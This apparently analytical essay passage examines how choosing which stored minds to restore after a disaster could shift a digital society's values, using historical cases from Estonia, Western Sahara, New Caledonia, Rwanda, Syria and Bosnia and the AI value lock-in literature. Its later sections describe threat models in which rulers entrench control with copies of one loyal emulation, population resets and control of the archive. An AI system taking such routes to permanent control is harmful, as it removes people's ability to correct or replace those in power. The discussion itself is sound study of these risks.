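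Descendants of the families that suffered most identified more strongly with their ethnic group, supported its leaders more, and were more hostile to Russia and more active in politics. But they were not more religiously radical, and their general political preferences did not differ. Persecution therefore seems to have strengthened people's loyalties without changing the rest of their outlook. However, families with a strong ethnic identity may talk more about their dead, and so report more losses. Russia's annexation of Crimea in the same year may also have affected some answers.

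Deportations can also change the people who carry them out or gain from them. Ferrara argues that participation probably made careerists and opportunists more committed to the cause, and that people who received the victims' houses and land had a reason to support the government that had provided them. They also had a reason to deny that the government had done wrong, since admitting it might mean giving the property back. The first residents of the digital city would likewise be using hardware that others were waiting for. Having gained from the selection, they could come to believe it was fair.

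### Where the comparison breaks down

A restorer might know far more about what people think than any of these governments did. China selected people by ethnicity, which changes the mix of opinions only indirectly, as the committee's selection by skill does. Suppose that 80 percent of a favoured ethnic group supports the government and 40 percent of everyone else does. If the favoured group grows from 7 to 41 percent of the population, as the Han share did in Xinjiang, overall support rises only from 43 to 56 percent.

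If a restorer tested copies to learn their opinions and applied the same ninefold favouritism directly to supporters, support would rise from 43 to 87 percent. The levels of support are invented, but the results differ only because the selection is more accurate. The weak or unplanned effects of past policies are therefore poor evidence that a well-informed restorer would fail, though they are better evidence about a committee that selects by job title or family name.

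States also had to work with the people who existed. They could encourage a favoured group to have children, but the children took twenty years to grow up and sometimes disagreed with their parents. A restorer could start a thousand adult copies of one loyal resident in an afternoon. No government has been able to do anything similar, so there is no historical evidence of how people would react to a large population of copies.

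A government that regretted a deportation could invite the survivors home, but it could not bring back the dead. Whether survivors could return often depended on a list or a date. In the digital city, a later council could still wake the excluded residents, which makes selective restoration easier to reverse than any expulsion, provided that the archive survives and the council is willing to open it.

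The evidence on backlash is the hardest to apply to stored minds. The Crimean Tatars remembered their exile and told their children about it, but a resident in storage experiences nothing and cannot organise, protest or tell anyone what happened. While the exclusion lasted, the restorer would face opposition only from running residents, such as friends who missed the absent person or neighbours who thought the selection unjust. If the restorer had selected by political views, few of those neighbours would share the views of the people left out.

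Resentment could still come later. A resident who woke after thirty years would find her home gone, her profession full of other people's copies and the council's reasons for passing her over in the public record. She could resent this within a day. If several hundred thousand people woke after being passed over in the same way, the restorer's original selection would have given them a shared cause that did not exist before the earthquake.

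## What happened when a list or a date decided who belonged?

A restorer who promised to revive everybody would still have to decide who had belonged to the city. Restorers usually use a list of members from some past date, called the reference date.

Suppose the digital city had 600,000 residents ten years before the earthquake, 30 percent of whom put security before freedom. Another 400,000 people then moved in, 55 percent of whom put security first, raising the city's share to 40 percent. If the restorer revives each person on the final register once, the share stays at 40 percent. If the restorer uses the ten-year-old register instead, the share falls to 30 percent, even though nobody asked the residents about their politics.

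Several real communities have used such a register to decide who could vote. After wars and massacres, governments have also used dates, deadlines and lists to decide who could come home.

### Estonia and Latvia

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia and Latvia in 1940. It deported or killed many of their people, and over the next half century large numbers of Russian speakers moved in from other Soviet republics. According to *Report on Citizenship Law* (Järve and Poleshchuk, 2019), the share of Estonia's population that was not ethnically Estonian rose from around 10 percent in 1940 to 38.5 percent in 1989.

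Estonia regained independence in 1991. In February 1992 its legislature brought back the citizenship law of 1938, as it had stood on 16 June 1940, the day of the Soviet ultimatum. People who had been citizens before that day became citizens again, along with their descendants. Everyone else had to apply for naturalisation and show that they knew Estonian.

The reference date applied regardless of ethnicity. About 80,000 people from ethnic minorities qualified under it, while ethnic Estonians who had moved in from elsewhere in the Soviet Union after 1940 did not. But those Estonians could apply for citizenship without taking the language test, and more than 25,000 people did so.

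The rule left out about a third of Estonia's population. The independence referendum in March 1991 had 1,144,309 eligible voters. The constitutional referendum in the summer of 1992 had only 689,319, a fall of 40 percent. Those left out could not vote on the constitution or in the parliamentary election that September, and every member of the new parliament was an ethnic Estonian.

A second date delayed the newcomers' return to the electorate. Residence counted towards ordinary naturalisation only from 30 March 1990, so no applicant could become a citizen this way before March 1993, six months after the election. About 5,000 people had applied by the time of the election. Estonians held a referendum on whether to let them vote, and 53 percent said no. Human Rights Watch objected that courts or legislatures, not a popular vote, should settle questions of individual rights. Non-citizens could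 still vote in local elections.

Latvia adopted a similar rule in October 1991, which also left out about a third of its residents. It passed no naturalisation law until 1994. But minorities had been a larger part of Latvia's population before 1940, so more of their descendants qualified. In the first parliamentary election, in June 1993, ethnic Latvians won the great majority of seats, but two parties that favoured easier citizenship won 20 of the 100.

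Defenders of the rule argued that the Soviet annexation had been illegal, so the old republics had never legally ceased to exist. On this view, Estonia in 1992 was recognising the citizens it already had, not taking citizenship away from anyone, and was treating Soviet-era settlers as immigrants who had arrived without its permission. Park (1995), in *Explaining Estonian Citizenship Policy*, notes that the United States cautiously supported the policy and had always spoken of Baltic independence as "regained".

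Kallas (2022) explains that most settlers thought of their move as no different from moving between two places in Russia, because no border separated the Soviet republics at the time. Many of the people left out had been born in Estonia. Russian officials called the policy "ethnic cleansing with velvet gloves", though nobody was forcing most of these residents to leave. The international lawyer Rein Müllerson, whom Järve and Poleshchuk quote, objected more carefully that putting everything back as it was after fifty years is "often more a legal fiction than a reality".

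The legal argument that the old state survived is strong, but it doesn't settle who should vote in it fifty years later. Estonia could have accepted that the republic had never ended and still offered citizenship to every permanent resident, as some members of the Centre Party proposed. Järve and Poleshchuk think the country's new leaders saw the settlers as a threat to the Estonian nation and used citizenship to limit their influence. Consistent with this, 52 percent of respondents in Latvia and 44 percent in Estonia supported limiting citizenship to the descendants of pre-1940 citizens in a 1993 survey, compared with 12 percent in Lithuania, where minorities were a much smaller part of the population.

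Estonia also provides some evidence of how much a reference date can change an electorate's opinions. In June 1994 pollsters asked whether about 10,000 retired Soviet military officers should receive permits to stay. Park reports that 53 percent of non-citizens wanted permits for all of them, compared with 9 percent of citizens. If the electorate of March 1991 had still been voting, and the two groups had kept these views, about 26 percent of voters would have supported permits for all the officers, so the date cut support by nearly two thirds.

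This is weak evidence about deeper values, because it was only one question and many non-citizens had a personal stake in it. The same poll found that 18 percent of non-citizens and practically no citizens supported Russian organisations. Politicians who wanted votes had little reason to loosen the rule, and Park expected any loosening to come from foreign pressure.

Some did come that way, after criticism from the Council of Europe and other international bodies. Nearly 163,000 people had naturalised in Estonia by September 2019. The share of residents without Estonian citizenship fell from 32 percent in 1992 to 15.6 percent in 2018, partly because some of them died or left the country. People excluded by the reference date could become citizens later, but those it admitted in 1992 wrote the constitution and set the terms for others to join them.

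### Western Sahara

The dispute over Western Sahara shows what can happen when neither side can impose its date. Spain counted about 74,000 people in a 1974 census of the territory, shortly before it withdrew. Morocco then took over most of the territory and fought the Polisario Front, which wants independence. Under a United Nations plan, the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in 1991 and a referendum in which Sahrawis, the territory's people, would choose between independence and joining Morocco.

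The plan started from the 1974 census. Polisario defended this as the last count before Morocco arrived and brought in settlers. Morocco replied that the census had missed many Sahrawis, including nomads and families who had fled Spanish rule. Both arguments have some merit, since a census is likely to miss some people who move with their herds, and a government that controls a territory can easily find new applicants.

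The UN allowed people missing from the census to apply, so it had to conduct tens of thousands of separate interviews instead of just searching a list. Tribal chiefs, or sheikhs, helped confirm who applicants were. The two sides argued over what to do if only one sheikh was present, and Morocco refused to limit the evidence to documents that Spain had issued. The commission left the most difficult cases, three groups of tribes, until last.

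MINURSO, the UN mission in charge of the referendum, examined 147,249 applicants in the first round and accepted 84,251. It then received 79,000 appeals. In the second round, which covered the contested groups, 51,220 people came forward and it accepted 2,130, or 4 percent. By early 2000 it had accepted about 86,000 voters in total, and appeals passed 130,000 after the second round.

Every appeal could require another hearing, and the two sides could not agree on what an applicant had to show to get one. At the end of 1999 the UN was still discussing with Morocco whether naming witnesses with new information was enough. The referendum never took place. According to the Moroccan news site Yabiladi, Polisario still insists on the 1974 census, but the Security Council's resolutions stopped referring to that plan years ago. In October 2025 the Council made Morocco's proposal for autonomy under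 Moroccan rule the basis for talks.

Both sides fought over the list because they thought they knew how the people on it would vote. According to another Yabiladi article, Moroccan diplomats said in 1998 that the list should contain 220,000 to 240,000 names, while the UN wanted no more than 100,000. Suppose that 70 percent of the 86,000 accepted voters favoured independence, but only 20 percent of another 150,000 did. Independence would win easily with the short list but get only 38 percent with the long one. These percentages are invented, since nobody has been able to poll the applicants freely, and both sides may have been wrong about how people would vote.

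A council in the digital city could face the same deadlock if some backups had lost their address records. Former neighbours might have to vouch for each mind, and those restored first could do most of the vouching.

### New Caledonia

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, shows how a date's effect can grow over time. Most of its indigenous Kanak people support independence, while most residents of European descent want to stay French. In the Nouméa Accord of 1998, the two camps agreed that only people who had lived in the territory for some time could vote for the three provincial assemblies, which also supply the members of the territory's Congress.

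At first the cutoff date moved forward each year, so a person who arrived in 2000 could expect to vote in 2010, after ten years of residence. In 2007 France changed its constitution to freeze the list. Only people who had settled before 8 November 1998 and some of their descendants could then vote, so someone who arrived in 2000 would never qualify. This table shows the results, using figures from the French parliamentarian Philippe Gosselin's report to the National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (2026).

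| Year | Voters on the general list | Excluded from provincial elections | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 117,179 | 8,738 | 7.5% |
| 2006 | 138,698 | 14,037 | 10.1% |
| 2007 | 145,786 | 18,957 | 13.0% |
| 2017 | 188,781 | 28,419 | 15.1% |
| 2018 | 209,338 | 41,660 | 19.9% |
| 2026 | 218,789 | 37,492 | 17.1% |

The freeze did not cause all of this rise. The jump in 2018 came largely from a campaign that registered people automatically before an independence referendum, and many of them must have been living there already. The later fall partly reflects people leaving after riots in 2024. Even so, 10,569 of the people excluded in 2026 had been born in New Caledonia, and 4,145 of those had customary civil status, a legal status for Kanak people, whose vote the freeze was meant to protect.

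Supporters of the freeze argue that a colonised people should not lose its chance of independence because the colonial power keeps sending settlers. The freeze was meant to preserve the political balance of 1998 until New Caledonians had decided their future. They voted on independence in 2018, 2020 and 2021, using a somewhat broader voter list. Independence lost each time, but most of its supporters boycotted the third vote, and the two sides disagree about whether the process is over.

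In December 2023, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, advised that the departures from equal suffrage would, over time, go beyond what the Nouméa Accord had required. The Constitutional Council nevertheless upheld the restricted electorate in September 2025. The Sénateurs CRCE (2025), a left-wing group in the French Senate, welcomed the ruling as confirming that the restriction had no expiry date.

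In May 2024 the National Assembly debated a bill to admit people who had lived there for at least ten years. Riots broke out during the debate, and the Assembly then approved the bill. Fourteen people died, and clashes between Kanak protesters and French forces continued for months. The government dropped the bill and postponed the provincial elections three times. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Canayer, 2026) describes the attempts at compromise that followed. In July 2025 the parties signed an agreement at Bougival, near Paris, to create a State of New Caledonia with its own nationality and a new electorate. The main independence alliance, the FLNKS, soon rejected it. A supplementary agreement followed in January 2026, but in April the National Assembly voted down the constitutional bill that would have put both agreements into effect.

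Parliament then made a smaller change, automatically adding voters born in New Caledonia to the provincial list. The territory's Congress supported this by 25 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. Members of the group around the FLNKS opposed the change because there was no wider agreement. Loyalists, who want to remain French, abstained because it left out the spouses of existing voters.

Elections finally took place on 28 June 2026, with 10,519 of these native-born voters on the list. Pro-independence parties won 26 seats in Congress, loyalists 24 and Éveil océanien, a Pacific islander party, four, according to Berria's *Kaledonia Berriko independentistek aurrea hartu diete loialistei Kongresurako bozetan* (2026). Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Congrès* (2026) reports that Éveil océanien then joined the loyalists to form a majority of 28 seats.

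The new voters probably had little effect on the result. Maclellan reports in *Loyalist surge in New Caledonia, but Congress remains balanced* (2026) that the main loyalist alliance won over 12,000 more votes in the populous Southern Province than in 2019. About 9,240 of the new voters lived there, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). If they turned out at the overall rate of 64 percent and all voted loyalist, they would account for only about half of the increase. Maclellan thinks the 2024 conflict pushed many non-Kanak voters in and around the capital towards the loyalists.

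The weight of each vote matters too. Maclellan's figures imply that the Southern Province had about 66 percent of registered voters, but the province supplies only 32 of the 54 members of Congress, or 59 percent. A restorer could give everyone a vote and still favour some districts, and an auditor who checked only the list of voters would miss the bias.

Talks on New Caledonia's future were suspended in late 2026. In November the French overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, said she would respect the local parties' choice not to resume them before the presidential term ends in 2027. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reports that she still expected changes to the territory's laws in the meantime. Voting records show how New Caledonians divide over independence, but little about whether the people on and off the list differ in other priorities.

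### Return to Rwanda

In Rwanda, people came home after others had died or fled. From 1959, attacks and political upheaval drove many of the Tutsi minority into exile, where their children grew up. The Hutu-led government said Rwanda was too crowded to take them all back. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a movement led mostly by Tutsi exiles in Uganda, invaded the country.

Under a peace agreement signed at Arusha in 1993, every refugee had the right to return, no matter how long ago they had left. To avoid disputes with the people now living in their homes, the agreement recommended that refugees who had left more than ten years earlier not reclaim their old property. The state would give them other land instead.

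Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. Some estimates are closer to a million. The RPF defeated the extremists' government, and about two million people, mainly Hutu, fled the country. Around 700,000 or 800,000 earlier exiles and their children came back over the next few years.

The number of Tutsi exiles who returned to Rwanda was similar to many estimates of the number killed. A census that counted only ethnic groups might have shown a Tutsi share close to the earlier one, even though the people were different. Many of the survivors had spent their lives in Rwanda as members of a threatened minority, while many returnees had grown up in Uganda, Burundi or Zaire, and some had never seen Rwanda. A restorer could likewise match the old city's total for each group while replacing most of the people.

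More than a million recent refugees returned to Rwanda in late 1996 and 1997, which restored the large Hutu majority. But people who had returned earlier already controlled the army, held the senior offices and lived in many of the houses the refugees had left empty. The government told people to give back houses when the owners returned, and in parts of the east it had earlier and later returnees divide the land. The restored majority did not regain political power. Paul Kagame, who had grown up as a refugee in Uganda, became the country's dominant leader in 1994 and its president in 2000.

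The new government defended the exiles' return as correcting an injustice that had lasted 35 years. It also removed ethnicity from identity cards and promoted a single Rwandan identity. In 2008 it decided that schools would replace French with English, which many returnees from Uganda already spoke. This was a visible change in convention, but it also had economic and diplomatic reasons. The return's effect on values is much harder to establish, because the genocide also changed the people who lived through it. Few Rwandans can criticise the government safely, so their survey answers may also hide what they think.

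### Return to Syria

In Syria the government relied more on property deadlines and security checks than on a single reference date. The civil war that began in 2011 drove more than half of the population from their homes, around six million of them abroad. Law No. 10 of 2018 allowed the state to mark out areas for redevelopment. Owners whose names were missing from the land registry had 30 days to prove their claims. After protests from abroad, the government extended this period to a year.

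Such a deadline favours people who are nearby, have papers and are not afraid of the authorities. Many refugees had lost their documents or feared arrest. A relative could claim on an owner's behalf, but the security services usually had to approve the authorization. Refugees in Lebanon who wanted to join organised returns had to submit their names, and Syrian officials refused some of them.

The government justified the law as a way to rebuild damaged districts and replace unplanned housing. President Bashar al-Assad had hinted at another attraction in 2017, when he said that the war had cost Syria many of its best young people but had given it "a healthier and more homogeneous society". Still, the law's effect cannot be separated from the effects of bombing, conscription and fear, any of which alone could have kept people away.

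Rebel forces overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the screening system collapsed with his government. By September 2025 the UN refugee agency had counted about one million returning refugees. Many found their homes in ruins or occupied by other families. Meanwhile, after massacres on the coast in March 2025, tens of thousands of Alawites, the religious minority to which Assad belongs, fled to Lebanon.

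In October 2025, local committees chose most members of Syria's parliament, and the interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, was to appoint a third of them. The new authorities had decided against a general election, arguing that millions of people were still displaced and that there was no reliable register of the population. Their argument was plausible, since a quick election would have excluded many refugees, but it also let the people already in power decide who would select the members. Someone restoring minds from a damaged archive could make the same argument.

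In 1962 Syria's government held a one-day census in the mainly Kurdish province of Hasakah and took citizenship from about 120,000 Kurds, many of whom could not prove that they had lived in Syria before 1945. Officials said the census was meant to find illegal immigrants from Turkey. President Assad restored some people's citizenship in 2011, and President al-Sharaa issued a decree in January 2026 to end the census's remaining effects.

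This is weak evidence of how the selection changed Syrians' values. People could not answer political surveys freely under Assad, and those who left differed from those who stayed in wealth, age and home region as well as politics.

### Return to Bosnia

Bosnia went furthest in trying to undo a wartime separation. The war of 1992 to 1995 killed about 100,000 people and drove some 2.2 million, half the population, from their homes. Armed forces expelled people by ethnicity to create territories with a secure majority of Serbs, Croats or Bosniaks (who are mostly Muslim). The Dayton peace agreement gave every refugee and displaced person the right to return to their original home and recover their property.

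The agreement also set a reference date for voting. Citizens listed in the 1991 census, the last before the war, could vote, and they were expected to do so in the municipality where they had lived that year. The negotiators wanted to prevent people who had expelled their neighbours from winning the vote in the emptied towns. But people could apply to vote somewhere else, and parties abused this option so widely in 1996 that international officials postponed the local elections.

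The right to return eventually worked well for property. International officials forced local authorities to act, and by the mid-2000s owners had won back the great majority of the roughly 200,000 homes they had claimed. By 2004 the UN refugee agency had counted a million returns, fewer than half of them to areas where another ethnic group was now in the majority.

Bosnia's population stayed largely separated by ethnicity. In the territory of Republika Srpska, the Serb-led half of the country, the Serb share of the population rose from a little over half in 1991 to 82 percent in the 2013 census. In the other half, the Federation, it fell from about 17 percent to under 3 percent. Republika Srpska's government disputed how the census counted people living abroad, but the number of people in dispute is far too small to explain the change.

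Many people took back their homes and then sold them or exchanged them with a family from the other side. By the time return was safe, they had jobs elsewhere and children in school. Older people were more willing to go back, especially to villages. The Dayton agreement gave individuals the right to reverse the expulsions, but it also recognised Republika Srpska, whose territory and majority the expulsions had helped to create. The agreement's defenders considered this necessary to end the war.

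The separation may have affected values, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. Many children study different curricula depending on their ethnic group, and most voters choose parties that represent their own group. The constitution encourages this by reserving the three seats of the presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. The war, the schools and the electoral system could each have strengthened group loyalties regardless of where people live.

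A Bosnian refugee family that waited ten years in Sweden built a life there and might not want to leave it, but a mind excluded from the digital city would have no other life to give up. A right to restoration could therefore reverse a selection more fully than the right to return did in Bosnia, if the city still had hardware and homes for everyone when the council finally honoured it.

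## Could the new values become permanent?

A right to restoration helps excluded residents only while somebody is willing to enforce it. If the people who gained from the selection could hold power indefinitely, they might never restore the others, and the choices of one emergency committee would then permanently determine the city's values.

The most detailed study of this danger is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before global value lock-in, as they define it, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. They focus mainly on cases that last at least millions of years.

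This definition is about powerful actors, not whole populations. In a restored city, 95 percent of people could agree on some issue without lock-in, if the council would readily change course when opinion changed. Lock-in could occur even in a divided city if a few officials with fixed values controlled its hardware. One city among many could also fix its own values without fixing those of the others.

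### Keeping values in stored minds

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It notes that a written constitution can last for centuries, but its writers can't explain how it applies to a technology they never imagined. A city that wanted to follow its founders' wishes for ever could keep snapshots of their minds and ask them how to handle new situations. If minds couldn't be emulated, an AI system might do the same job after long discussions with the founders about difficult cases.

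The stored minds would also have to survive without errors. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and go by the majority. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. More efficient codes need much less extra storage. None of this helps if an earthquake destroys the whole data centre, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places and replace any that it lost.

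When a new kind of dilemma came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of a founder from the original snapshot, explain the case and ask for a ruling. The copy's values would have had almost no time to change. The explanation might still influence it, so the institution could start many copies, give each the arguments in a different order and let them compare conclusions. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, likens consulting founders in this way to the US Supreme Court being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant.

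Fresh judges could not run a city from day to day. An engineer has to learn how a particular power plant behaves, and learning might change her values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest frequently resetting working systems to a state the institution has tested. On long projects, copies that had spent less time on the problem could check the work of copies that had spent more. The researchers add that treating human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems.

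### Would learning or argument change the values anyway?

Error correction guarantees that a computer runs a mind correctly, but the mind can still change its opinions. If emulations changed as slowly as the adults in the panel surveys, and each decade's change were independent of the last, a typical mind would move about 10 points on the city's security scale in a thousand years of experience. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the survey data. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would experience those thousand years in ten calendar years.

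Hanson makes a similar objection in his Overcoming Bias blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but programmers keep changing it, and it tends to stop working well as the systems around it change. Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part that learning does not change. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that this may be right, since human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions.

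These objections are strong against the idea that immortality alone would keep values stable, but weaker against the idea that frequent resets would. A system restarted every morning has little time to drift, though it also has little time to gain experience.

A harder problem arises if some argument convinces every fresh copy that the founders were wrong. A cautious institution could keep that argument away from its systems, forbid philosophy, or even stop technical progress. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that if careful reflection leads people to similar conclusions wherever they start, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve very different values. In the digital city, people who prioritize freedom and people who prioritize security might come to agree after a few centuries of discussion, so it would matter less whom the committee had woken first.

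Nobody knows whether moral views converge like this. Even if they do, people have to have the discussion first. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate and on having to justify one's views to people who disagree, and a dictator never has to meet such people. A city that left most dissenters in storage would have a milder form of the same problem.

### How confident are the researchers?

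Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that values can be stored without loss and that an already dominant institution can be defended. They are less sure that AI systems can be given the intended values and that drift can be prevented. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

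They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. They put the chance that stability for a trillion years is feasible at 20 percent or more, and think an encounter with an alien civilisation is the most likely thing to disrupt it. All these judgements are about whether such stability is possible, not whether anyone would choose it.

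One condition for lock-in is a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody has solved it, but Finnveden and his co-authors point out that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version. The AI doesn't have to be smarter than people, and its values only have to be close to its makers' own. An institution without competitors could also use slow and expensive methods to check its systems.

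Although emulations already have human goals, copies of one person might each put their own happiness first and come into conflict, and human values drift more than a designed system's need to. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore expects purpose-built AI to preserve values better than emulations would. It also expects such AI to arrive earlier. This makes the case for lock-in weaker for a city made up only of restored people than for one with AI officials.

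### One trusted mind in every office

Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and police officers, who could refuse an order or join a coup. In a 2010 paper, Shulman described how a ruler could avoid this risk by saving one emulation in a state of proven loyalty and staffing the whole army, civil service and police force with copies made from that state. Regular resets would stop their views from changing. The ruler might even assign one copy to watch each of the other residents.

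In the first year of the digital city, that would mean 50,000 officials from a single lineage and 50,000 ordinary residents. The residents could be a perfect sample of the old population and still have no influence over the people who enforced the law. An auditor who compared only the residents' opinions with the archive would find nothing wrong.

Shulman noted that a force made up of copies of one saved mind could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Which it did would depend on the mind that was copied. If the original officer would refuse to shoot at a crowd, so would all her copies, and a ruler who had staffed the army with them would have no other soldiers to send. A constitution guarded only by such copies would also be vulnerable, because an argument or a threat that worked on one guardian would probably work on all of them.

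*Persistent Path-Dependence* gives an example in which Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The evidence is mixed on whether immortality would matter most in that case. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the paper also cites a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, and filling those posts with loyal copies would protect Stalin more than living for ever.

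Hanson doubted that shared values would work on this scale. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he observed that brains and small teams agree closely on values, while species and nations agree much less. Minds with identical values can also coordinate badly, and a mind shaped for complete loyalty might lose some of its agility. These weaknesses could ruin a government in a competitive world, but a government without competitors could survive them.

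### Resetting a whole community

Karnofsky's essay on digital people, on Cold Takes, describes a more direct method. Whoever programs a virtual city could have the software return the city and everyone in it to an earlier state whenever a particular thing changed, such as who was in power or which religion was dominant. Each reset would in effect restore every resident from backups made on the same earlier date, without a catastrophe having to happen first. For example, if a reform party won an election, the software could return the voters to their state before the campaign, with no memory of it.

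Karnofsky found this disturbing, but pointed out that the same software could prevent anyone from becoming a dictator or repealing basic rights. It would also leave the city open to outside interference, because anyone who could reach the server could alter or destroy it.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, asked why past emperors and dictators could not keep their societies as they were. Rulers died, new generations replaced old ones, and governments could not watch everybody. Droughts and other natural events upset their plans, and many governments wanted to improve things. Technology could weaken all of these causes of change. He thought competition between societies was the cause most likely to remain, and said he was "far from confident" in his reasoning.

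The loss of generational turnover matters especially in a restored city because so few adults change their minds. If restored residents neither die nor have children, most new people come from the archive. Whoever controls the archive then decides how the population changes, which would otherwise depend on births and deaths.

### A first batch that chooses the rest

Control of the archive might pass to the first residents to wake. Suppose again that the archive holds 400 supporters and 600 opponents of a policy, and that the restorer revives 50 minds first, 30 of them supporters. The restorer then steps down and lets the residents vote on whom to restore next. If the 30 supporters use their majority to admit only people who agree with them, the remaining 370 supporters wake and the other 580 opponents stay in storage. The city ends up with 400 supporters among 420 residents, or 95 percent.

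A lottery for the 50 places would give supporters a majority only about one time in twenty, so a batch with 30 supporters was probably chosen by some criterion such as skill. But a representative batch of 20 supporters and 30 opponents would not solve the problem, because the opponents could use the same power to reduce support to 3 percent.

| Supporters among the first 50 | Who controls admissions | Final population | Final support |
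|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Supporters | 400 supporters, 20 opponents | 95% |
| 26 | Supporters | 400 supporters, 24 opponents | 94% |
| 24 | Opponents | 24 supporters, 600 opponents | 4% |
| 20 | Opponents | 20 supporters, 600 opponents | 3% |

Replacing two supporters with two opponents in the first batch moves the final result by 90 percentage points. Unlike the committed minorities in the critical-mass experiments, the first residents do not have to persuade anyone, because they can simply refuse to restore people with different values.

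The majority also becomes harder to defeat as it grows. At the start, the archive would open to everyone if six of the 30 supporters voted with the opponents. Once all 400 supporters are awake, 191 of them would have to switch. If changing the constitution takes a two-thirds vote, the first 30 supporters cannot do it alone, but they can after admitting ten more. MacAskill calls this general pattern "lock-in escape velocity". His example is a world government that can expect to stay in power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure another forty.

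The new values could become permanent without anyone in the city having a long-term plan. Each decision could look responsible to the people who made it. If they believed that only the policy prevented another disaster, waking 580 people who would repeal it might seem reckless. They could even appear generous by restoring 379 more opponents, and they would still win every vote by 400 to 399.

The example assumes that residents vote as a bloc, know what every stored person thinks and never change their minds. Real residents would have husbands, sisters and old colleagues in storage, including some with opposing views, and would want them back. Six supporters who missed their families would be enough to defeat the plan at the first vote. The danger is much greater if the majority can admit its first few dozen allies before anyone else can object.

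Small steps could also make the new values less likely to become permanent. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagined a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates might find that they needed more time and adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then renew or replace it as they learned more. The first 50 residents could similarly make only short-term rules while others woke.

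Jacob Watts, a commenter on the essay, objected that each renewal would fix the rules for longer. Watts also saw less reason for this process to speed up. People who are still deliberating can change their goals, while a government that wants to stay in power keeps the same goal. The history of emergency powers gives some support to the worry about renewals, since temporary rules often suit the people who decide whether to renew them.

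### The archive as a way back

A later council in the city with 95 percent support could still restore the 580 stored opponents, and support would return to 40 percent as soon as they woke.

That possibility lasts until someone deletes the snapshots or they decay. Even partial deletion could matter. If the council erased 201 of the 580 stored opponents, perhaps to free space for new backups, supporters would keep their majority even if everyone else were restored.

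Decay could do the same without anyone intending it. Suppose the archive has copies in three places, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed every year. If the city replaces each lost copy by the end of the year, the chance of losing all three in the same year within a century is about 0.01 percent. If nobody replaces them, the chance that all three are gone after a century is about 25 percent. The snapshots would also be useless if no working computer could still run them, a form of the decay that Hanson sees in old software. A council that did not want to wake the opponents could cut the maintenance budget.

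The technology that keeps perfect copies of a regime's founders and judges could preserve their critics equally well. To get rid of the critics' copies, the regime would have to choose to neglect or erase them.

An intact archive that nobody will open is a harder case. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), called key features of a civilisation locked in when they are "almost impossible to change". The city is not locked in by that standard, since any council could order the restorations tomorrow. *AGI and Lock-in* would count it as locked in once the people in power are very unlikely to adopt different values, even if nothing prevents them. MacAskill prefers this approach because he regards rulers who could change course but won't as a central example of lock-in. It also fits the archive better, because the residents who control the archive would lose power by opening it, so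 their ability to open it does little to help the opponents stored there.

Time could help the stored residents, because each new council could decide to open the archive. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of the next hundred would. But any council might instead delete the archive, which no later council could undo. If deletion were three times as likely as opening in every term, the archive would have only a 25 percent chance of ever opening. Its chance of opening therefore depends less on how long the city lasts than on how likely councils are to open it rather than delete it.

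Karnofsky similarly argued that a society has to keep avoiding lock-in, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it last indefinitely. The archive gives a restored city a second chance that other societies lack, but only if someone keeps the archive safe.

### Would rivals prevent it?

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered both people and disloyal systems, and use them to watch for threats. If the institution were not dominant, rivals could invade it or show its members a more attractive way of life. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

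A local disaster is unlikely to lead to global value lock-in, however unfair the restoration. The digital city would be far from dominant after its earthquake. It would depend on outside manufacturers for hardware, and they could refuse to supply a council that kept half a million people in storage. Other cities might also hold copies of the archive and restore the missing residents themselves.

If only one archive and one group of restorers survived a global catastrophe, the group might face no competitors. It would then have dominance, usually the most demanding condition for lock-in, without having conquered anybody. This is an inference from Finnveden and his co-authors' argument about dominant institutions, which they did not apply to restoration. The restorers would be weak at first, and they could not be sure that no other group had survived.

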